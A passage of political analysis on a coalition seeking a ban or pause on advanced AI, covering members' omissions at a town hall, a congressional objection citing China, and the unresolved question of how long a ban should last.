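Some groups in the coalition leave out other awkward subjects too. Spitfire News reported that at a Manhattan town hall, Humans First, which signed the Declaration, only briefly mentioned its support for a disputed Florida bill on children's use of chatbots. The group called itself nonpartisan, though its social media accounts openly featured its MAGA members. An audience that later looks up what the organisers left out may feel misled, and so may supporters who discover that their allies want a ban of a very different length.

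So far the omission has done little harm, because the main opponents object to any halt. Johnson told CNN, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us". His objection applies to a one-year pause as much as to a permanent ban, so an end date would not have answered it.

Speaking to both camps will cause problems if the campaign succeeds. If Trump and Xi ever negotiated the treaty that Sanders wants, their officials would have to decide when it would expire or who could end it. Governments at the UN all opposed cloning babies, but they failed to agree on a treaty because they could not settle what else it should cover. The coalition knows about its disagreement in advance, so it could ask its members now whether they would accept a ban that lasts only until certain conditions are met.
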